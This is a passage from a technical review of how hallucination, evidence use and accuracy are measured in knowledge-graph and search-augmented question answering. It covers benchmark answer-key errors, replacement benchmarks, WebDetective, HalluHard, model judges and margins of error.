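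This suggests that thinking should help a model read a table of triples but could do harm when a triple is missing. The benefit is uncertain, because Canedo found that asking models to reason step by step over triples slightly lowered F1, by 2 points on two-hop questions and 4 on three-hop ones. That result may differ from the prediction because prompting a model to think step by step is not the same as using its built-in thinking mode.

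Without evidence, a model can reconsider its answer but has no new facts to check it against. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3's answers to trivia questions with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

The effect of more thinking on hallucination varies, even on similar tasks. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2025), more thinking reduced hallucination in Grok-3 mini and a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, but increased it in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates could be affected by whether a model declined or guessed when unsure. In *PhantomBench* (2026), whose questions are about things that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated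 more than other models. Yet GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, so the amount of reasoning can't fully explain the difference.

Strict instructions can also make a model's errors harder to notice. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list famous journal articles on computer science topics where most important work appears at conferences. The models could not search, and the prompt told them to fill in every field. With little or no reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 66% of Gemini's were real papers that had not appeared in journals. Reasoning reduced these figures to 13% and 26%, but both models invented more papers and more often assigned real conference papers to journals. A false journal reference is harder to notice than a real conference paper because it appears to follow the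 instructions.

### When the evidence arrives late

A search-augmented reasoning model often writes a long chain of reasoning before its search results arrive. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes the results harder to use. Three reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and QwQ-32B) answered questions from 2WikiMultihop using the Search-o1 method. The researchers varied how much each model wrote before its only search. They made sure the search returned every document the model needed, so that missing evidence couldn't explain a drop in F1. F1 fell for all three models as the reasoning before the search grew longer.

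Yu and colleagues believe that the earlier reasoning distorts how the model reads the documents. To measure this, they calculated the following for each token in a document and averaged the results:

interference = log(attention to earlier reasoning / attention to the document)

Interference rose with the length of the reasoning. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because longer reasoning contains more tokens to attend to. If the model gave every token equal attention, doubling the reasoning would roughly double the ratio without any change in how the model treated the document. Interference could also come from the model sticking to an early guess.

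The proposed remedy, SAKE, provides better evidence. It puts the search results at the start of the prompt as well as in their usual place after the reasoning, and requires no training. The table shows F1 for Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, this time with ordinary searches that could miss documents:

| Where the search results appear | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reasoning (Search-o1) | 25.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% |
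| After the reasoning, twice | 26.6% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| At the start only | 31.4% | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| At the start and after the reasoning (SAKE) | 35.2% | 18.0% | 14.6% |
| One search before any reasoning (standard RAG) | 32.0% | 22.0% | 15.8% |

Repeating the results after the reasoning helped little or did harm, so the benefit comes from putting them at the start. But standard RAG did better than SAKE on three-hop and four-hop questions with this model. With QwQ-32B, SAKE did better on all three kinds of question in MuSiQue.

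These experiments used text, and their F1 scores do not show whether the models gave more false answers or only less complete ones. The same problem could affect graph searches, since Search-on-Graph also adds each table of triples after the model's earlier reasoning and searches. Copying the latest table to the start of the prompt would be a simple change to test.

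## Measuring accuracy, evidence and hallucination

An accuracy score combines answers a system found by searching with answers its model could already give from memory. Llama-3.1-8B answers about 62% of WebQSP questions correctly without a graph. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to search and reached 91.7%, but that score doesn't show how many answers still came from memory. On Mintaka, a set of questions written by people, Cattaneo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% alone and 79.9% with paths from a RoG retriever trained for that benchmark. The second score alone wouldn't show that the paths added only 0.8 percentage points.

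Newer models know more than older ones, but they score only slightly higher on WebQSP. When El Khatib and Difallah tested models without a graph, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.0%, GPT-4 76.4%, GPT-5.5 79.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 80.7%. On CWQ, the same four models ranged from 54% to 74%. One likely reason for the narrower range on WebQSP is that many of its reference answers are wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

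Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets by hand. They judged only 57% correct on average, though the share ranged from 20% to 99% across the datasets. Four of the datasets have already come up:

| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
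| CWQ | 300 | 49% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |

The samples are small, so the true figure for WebQSP could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The rest of the sampled questions had wrong reference answers or were poor questions. In WebQSP, the reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", and the answer for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. The poor questions include what George Wilson does for a living, with no indication of which George Wilson, and what to do in Atlanta today with kids.

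If only 52% of WebQSP is sound, a system that scores 91.7% must get at least 40 of its 92 points by matching the reference answers to faulty questions, even if it answers every sound question correctly. It can match them because those answers came from Freebase. A system that searches Freebase finds the same outdated president of Peru, while a model that correctly names the current one loses a point. A system trained on WebQSP can also learn its annotators' habits. Some of these matches are harmless, since an ambiguous question can still have a reasonable answer, but a high score on WebQSP partly measures agreement with an old database.

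The problem isn't limited to Freebase. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Soru and Oyewale, 2026) describes an agent that writes SPARQL queries for DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and revises its own prompts and code after each round of testing. The agent answered only 22% of questions correctly. Most of its mistakes came from choosing the wrong relation, but on several questions the scoring also seemed to penalise correct queries, because DBpedia can store the same kind of fact under more than one relation.

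### Two replacement benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement called KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions based on Wikidata. Their software starts from a well-known entity, collects about 15 neighbouring entities and asks GPT-4.1 whether they contain enough information for a question of at least two hops. If not, GPT-4.1 picks entities to explore further until there is enough. GPT-4.1 then writes the question, the answer, the supporting triples and a SPARQL query. The software allows up to three attempts to repair the query, and keeps the question only if the query returns the same answer. The researchers checked 300 questions and found 289 correct, or 96%.

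GTSQA, from Cattaneo and colleagues, also pairs each question with the triples needed to answer it, which is what makes it possible to measure evidence coverage. Its construction is stricter in several ways:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a question from a random piece of Wikidata, along with the answer, the necessary triples, the entities the question names and a SPARQL query.
2. The software runs the query on a copy of Wikidata from July 2025, which removes outdated facts and finds every valid answer.
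3. Another model rewrites the question in more natural English.
4. For the test set, the software keeps only questions that need every entity they name.
5. GPT-4o-mini has to answer each test question correctly twice when it has the necessary triples in its prompt.

The last step removed only 8 of 1,630 candidates, so it probably didn't make the test much easier. Two people each reviewed the same 150 test questions, and for 93% of the questions, both found no more than minor problems with clarity. Of the 1,622 questions in the final test set, 47% have evidence arranged in a shape that never appears in the training questions, and 37% use a relation that never appears there.

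The next table compares the two benchmarks. For KGQAGen-10k, it shows the share of questions for which the first answer was correct, and for GTSQA, the share with at least one correct answer. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers for all four graph systems in the GTSQA tests. In the KGQAGen-10k tests, three of the systems used GPT-4o, while RoG used the much weaker LLaMA2-7B.

| System | KGQAGen-10k | GTSQA |
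|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| RoG | 21.3% | 67.5% |
| GCR | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| Think-on-Graph | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 54.0% | 41.7% |

The four graph systems rank in reverse order on WebQSP and GTSQA, so a ranking from one benchmark is a poor guide to another. RoG ranks higher on GTSQA mostly because of the change of model. GCR beat RoG by about 7 points on WebQSP but trails it by 11 on GTSQA, partly because Cattaneo and colleagues limited GCR to two-hop paths to save computing time.

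On KGQAGen-10k, searching the graph seems to add very little. GPT-4o scored 47.9% from memory, only 6 points below Plan-on-Graph, but 89.6% when the researchers gave it the supporting triples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, which is probably right. However, Cattaneo and colleagues, whose dataset competes with this one, point out that the test started each graph search from the entity that the software had used to build the question. That entity might not appear in the question at all, which would send the search to the wrong place, and it was often the answer, which would make the search too easy. They also found that 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answer.

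GTSQA's lists of triples also cast doubt on some older measurements of evidence. Without such lists, researchers have usually treated the shortest paths between the question's entities and the answer as the evidence, as SubgraphRAG did. On four-hop GTSQA questions, only 13% of the triples on those paths belong to the real evidence. Training three retrieval systems on the real evidence instead of the shortest paths raised their scores by 3 to 6 points.

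### Questions newer than the model

Both replacements draw on Wikidata, and models have seen much of the same information in training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, show how much this can matter. They asked three Qwen models the same sports questions, written in March 2024, without letting them search. Qwen2-72B, whose training data ended in June 2023, got 16% right. Qwen3-32B, which is less than half the size but whose data ended in mid-2024, got 33%. On questions about fast-changing facts, the scores were 4% and 27%.

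Lin and colleagues attribute most of the sevenfold improvement on recent facts to the later training data, since Qwen3-32B's rating on a public chatbot leaderboard was only 6.7% higher. That percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The 84-point gap corresponds to winning about 62% of head-to-head comparisons, so Qwen3-32B was also a noticeably better model overall. Still, general ability is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on recent facts.

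One way to detect memorisation is to disguise the entities, as GraphWalk and BRINK did. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this test for formal queries. A model writes each query three times: with no help, with the correct identifiers in the prompt, and with made-up identifiers instead. A model that has learned the task should do about equally well with correct and made-up identifiers, while one that has memorised the benchmark's queries should do worse with the made-up ones.

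Lin and colleagues instead use facts that should be too new for the model to know. Their benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, has 2,869 questions about recent scientific papers in reinforcement learning, governance and policy, and bioinformatics. A language model extracts a graph from the papers, and another writes questions from paths in the graph and the text behind them. A model also judges the answers. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, averaged over five runs:

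| Method | Reinforcement learning | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 37.8% | 43.6% | 39.9% |
| Neighbouring triples only | 27.6% | 29.6% | 40.7% |
| Text search | 43.7% | 41.8% | 48.6% |
| Text search and neighbouring triples | 49.4% | 47.3% | 59.0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 40.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| EvoReasoner | 75.7% | 69.2% | 75.9% |

Text and triples together work better than text alone, and EvoReasoner, which chooses its evidence carefully, does far better than either. But EvoReasoner comes from the same line of research as the software that built the graph, so another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of its advantage.

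The benchmark doesn't entirely prevent models from answering from memory either. A score of around 40% without retrieval would be hard to explain if every answer were newer than the model. Much of that score comes from counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if, for example, the researchers had used a different method. Qwen2.5-72B answered 83% to 92% of these correctly without retrieval when it reasoned step by step, because they call for a sensible argument more than a fact. On single-hop questions it still scored 25% to 32%, since new papers repeat many old facts.

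The counterfactual questions also show that accuracy scoring can penalise caution. When Qwen2.5-72B received only the neighbouring triples, its score on these questions fell to between 0% and 8%. Lin and colleagues found that the model often answered "I don't know", which they regard as too cautious. However, "I don't know" would have been the right response for a user who wanted only answers that the graph supports.

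### WebDetective: failed searches, misused facts and refusals

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark that separates these outcomes. Its 200 questions need two to four hops between Wikipedia pages. Hyperlinks connect the pages in a network, but the facts are in ordinary text, so the benchmark does not test search over a knowledge graph.

Most multi-hop questions describe the route to the answer. The apple-tree question, for example, indicates that the model should find a state and then its capital. WebDetective asks only "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" and removes the direct route. The model has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes, and that her husband is Graham Cornes. The software hides each name until the model has visited the page before it, so the model can't search for a later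 step directly. (The reasoning is plausible but not watertight, since brothers can have different fathers.)

The researchers first check whether a model had enough information to answer. They look at which pages it visited and then test its memory of any missing step with a question such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?" A model can therefore have enough information without having retrieved it, which makes this a looser standard than a supported answer. Two F1 scores then measure how well the model used sufficient information and how well it recognised when to decline. These are some of the results for 25 models from 2025:

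| Model | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Use of information (F1) | Appropriate refusal (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 had enough information to answer 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28% of the questions despite having the information it needed. Qwen3-235B-Thinking found nearly as much information as Grok-4 but answered fewer than half as many questions correctly, so better search would do little to improve its accuracy.

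Song and colleagues suggest that current models have to trade competence against caution, because the ones that use information best rarely decline to answer. Grok-4 is a counterexample, since it used information better than any other model and matched GPT-5's accuracy, but had a refusal score four times as high as GPT-5's.

The test of sufficient information isn't perfect. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but, according to the test, had enough information for only 16%, so for at least 8% of the questions it either guessed correctly or had information the test missed.

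The researchers also built EvidenceLoop, a system that addresses these weaknesses. It stores each piece of evidence with a number, and a checker compares every claim in a proposed answer with the evidence behind it before accepting the answer. EvidenceLoop raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 20% to 25%, a gain of ten questions. It also ran several searches in parallel over several rounds, so the checking may not account for the whole gain.

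### HalluHard: hallucination with web search

Unlike these benchmarks, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts false statements in longer answers, using models that search the web. It tests text search, so its rates can't be transferred directly to a model that searches a knowledge graph.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program picks out individual claims, fetches the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge instead counts the responses that contain an invented package or function.

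| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search cut the average rate substantially for both models. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude Opus 4.5 with programming.

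Search reduced invented sources much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still cited a source that didn't support them. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 with search were 6.4% and 51.6%. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but claims that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper specifies that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

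This error resembles using a path that exists in the graph but answers a different question. It should be easier to spot in a graph than in a PDF, because a triple contains one fact and a PDF may run to 40 pages.

HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, as well as a false statement presented as fact. Its unit of measurement also matters, because the same system can have very different hallucination rates per claim and per response. If 30% of individual claims fail, and failures are independent, a response with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failed claim.

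### A worked scorecard

A few counts are enough to keep these outcomes apart. Here are two invented systems, each with 100 trajectories on the same questions:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 50 | 64 |
| Correct but unsupported | 28 | 6 |
| False answer | 18 | 8 |
| Declined to answer | 4 | 22 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

| Measure | System A | System B |
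|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 70% |
| Supported accuracy | 50% | 64% |
| Hallucination rate among answered questions | 18/96 = 19% | 8/78 = 10% |
| Abstention rate | 4% | 22% |

A's accuracy is 8 points higher than B's, and most leaderboards would rank it first, but B's supported accuracy is 14 points higher and its answers are wrong about half as often.

If each wrong answer subtracts *c* points, A scores 78 − 18*c* and B scores 70 − 8*c*, so B scores higher when *c* is above 0.8.

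The abstention rate also needs to be broken down by whether the system had retrieved the evidence. If B had retrieved all the evidence for 15 of the 22 questions it declined, it would mainly need to get better at reading its results. If it had retrieved the evidence for none of them, it would have been right to decline and would need better search.

Errors in the answer key could also reverse the result. Suppose that ten of A's 18 "false" answers are true but were marked wrong because the reference answers are out of date. A's hallucination rate then falls to 8/96, or 8%, slightly below B's. The error rates that Zhang and colleagues found in WebQSP make this realistic.

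### Exact match and model judges

Exact match can count a true answer as wrong because of its wording. WebQSP's answer to what the Australian dollar is called is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" fails. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini review every answer that failed exact match and accept those with the same meaning:

| System on KGQAGen-10k | Exact match | With GPT-4o-mini as judge |
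|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no graph | 47.9% | 57.5% |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o with the supporting triples | 89.6% | 92.2% |

Scoring with the judge instead of exact match raised the results of GPT-4o and Plan-on-Graph by about 10 points each. It raised the result of the system given the right triples by less than 3, probably because a model with those triples in its prompt can copy the name exactly as the graph spells it. Exact match therefore exaggerated the benefit of perfect retrieval by about 7 points, but not Plan-on-Graph's smaller lead over GPT-4o.

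This judge reviews only failures, so it can raise a score but never lower it. If the judge is too lenient, every system's score will be too high.

The form of the question can matter even more than the wording of the answer. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search on 967 four-hop questions that combine facts, some of them from Wikidata, with a step of arithmetic. Reasoning step by step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 55.4% to 73.1% when it could choose among four options, but lowered its exact-match score from 20.7% to 14.8% when it had to write the answer itself. Longer responses may be harder to match exactly, and four options let a model eliminate wrong answers or guess.

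Judges also make mistakes. HalluHard's judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two humans. But the check covered only about 120 claims from ten responses, all about research. If the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims at the same rate of 12%, a measured hallucination rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the judge is equally strict with each model's style.

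### Repeated runs and copied scores

Small leads are common in this field, and many are too small to trust. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% margin of sampling error is 7 points either way for a score of 50% on WebDetective's 200 questions, and 1.3 points for a score of 91.7% on WebQSP's 1,639 test questions. Search-on-Graph-R1's lead of 0.4 points over its untrained predecessor on WebQSP is about seven questions.

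Comparing the two systems question by question would give a sharper test. Suppose they disagreed on 53 questions, and the new system was right on 30 and the old one on 23. The new system would lead by seven questions, but 53 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 40% of the time.

A system can also give different answers from one run to the next. In the HybridRAG-Bench tests, the standard deviation over five runs was usually below 1 point, but it was 4.9 points for text search with Qwen2.5-72B on the governance questions and 5.2 points for another method on bioinformatics. In those two cases, a single run could have scored well above or below the method's average.

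Training adds more variation, because two models trained in the same way can end up different. Cattaneo and colleagues trained each retriever three times and compared the averages question by question, which makes gains of 3 points credible. Sun and colleagues describe their results for each training stage as means and standard deviations over three runs, but their table omits the deviations. The missing deviations matter little for the effect of imitation, which was worth tens of points, but more for that of reinforcement learning, which added about 1 to 2.5 points.

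Papers often copy the scores of competing systems from other papers. Sun and colleagues used the score from the best configuration that each paper reported. Copying scores saves a lot of work and avoids the suspicion that the researchers ran a competitor badly, but the systems may have used different models, prompts, samples and scoring rules. Such differences probably explain why GPT-4o without a graph scores only 68.4% on WebQSP in the Search-on-Graph paper, lower than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo in El Khatib and Difallah's tests.

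Different teams can get different scores when they rerun the same system. Two teams tested Plan-on-Graph on GTSQA with GPT-4o-mini, and one got 32.9% while the other got 39.3%. Comparisons are most informative when every system uses the same model and scoring rule, and when that model is also tested without a graph.

### Few tests of the newest models

There are still very few published graph tests of frontier models from late 2026. El Khatib and Difallah's September results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are among the most recent. They use WebQSP and CWQ, so they are subject to all the faults in those benchmarks' answer keys.

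*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (October 2026) uses GPT-6-Luna on 710 requests from three datasets to compare an agent that writes its own operations for querying the graph with one limited to a fixed set of graph tools. In the three cases it describes in detail, the agent that wrote its own operations ranked a correct node at the top, and the other ranked a wrong one there. These cases illustrate how custom code can help, but they were chosen because it did. They also show only how the agents ranked nodes, not how often GPT-6-Luna would make a false or unsupported statement when writing an answer from those nodes.
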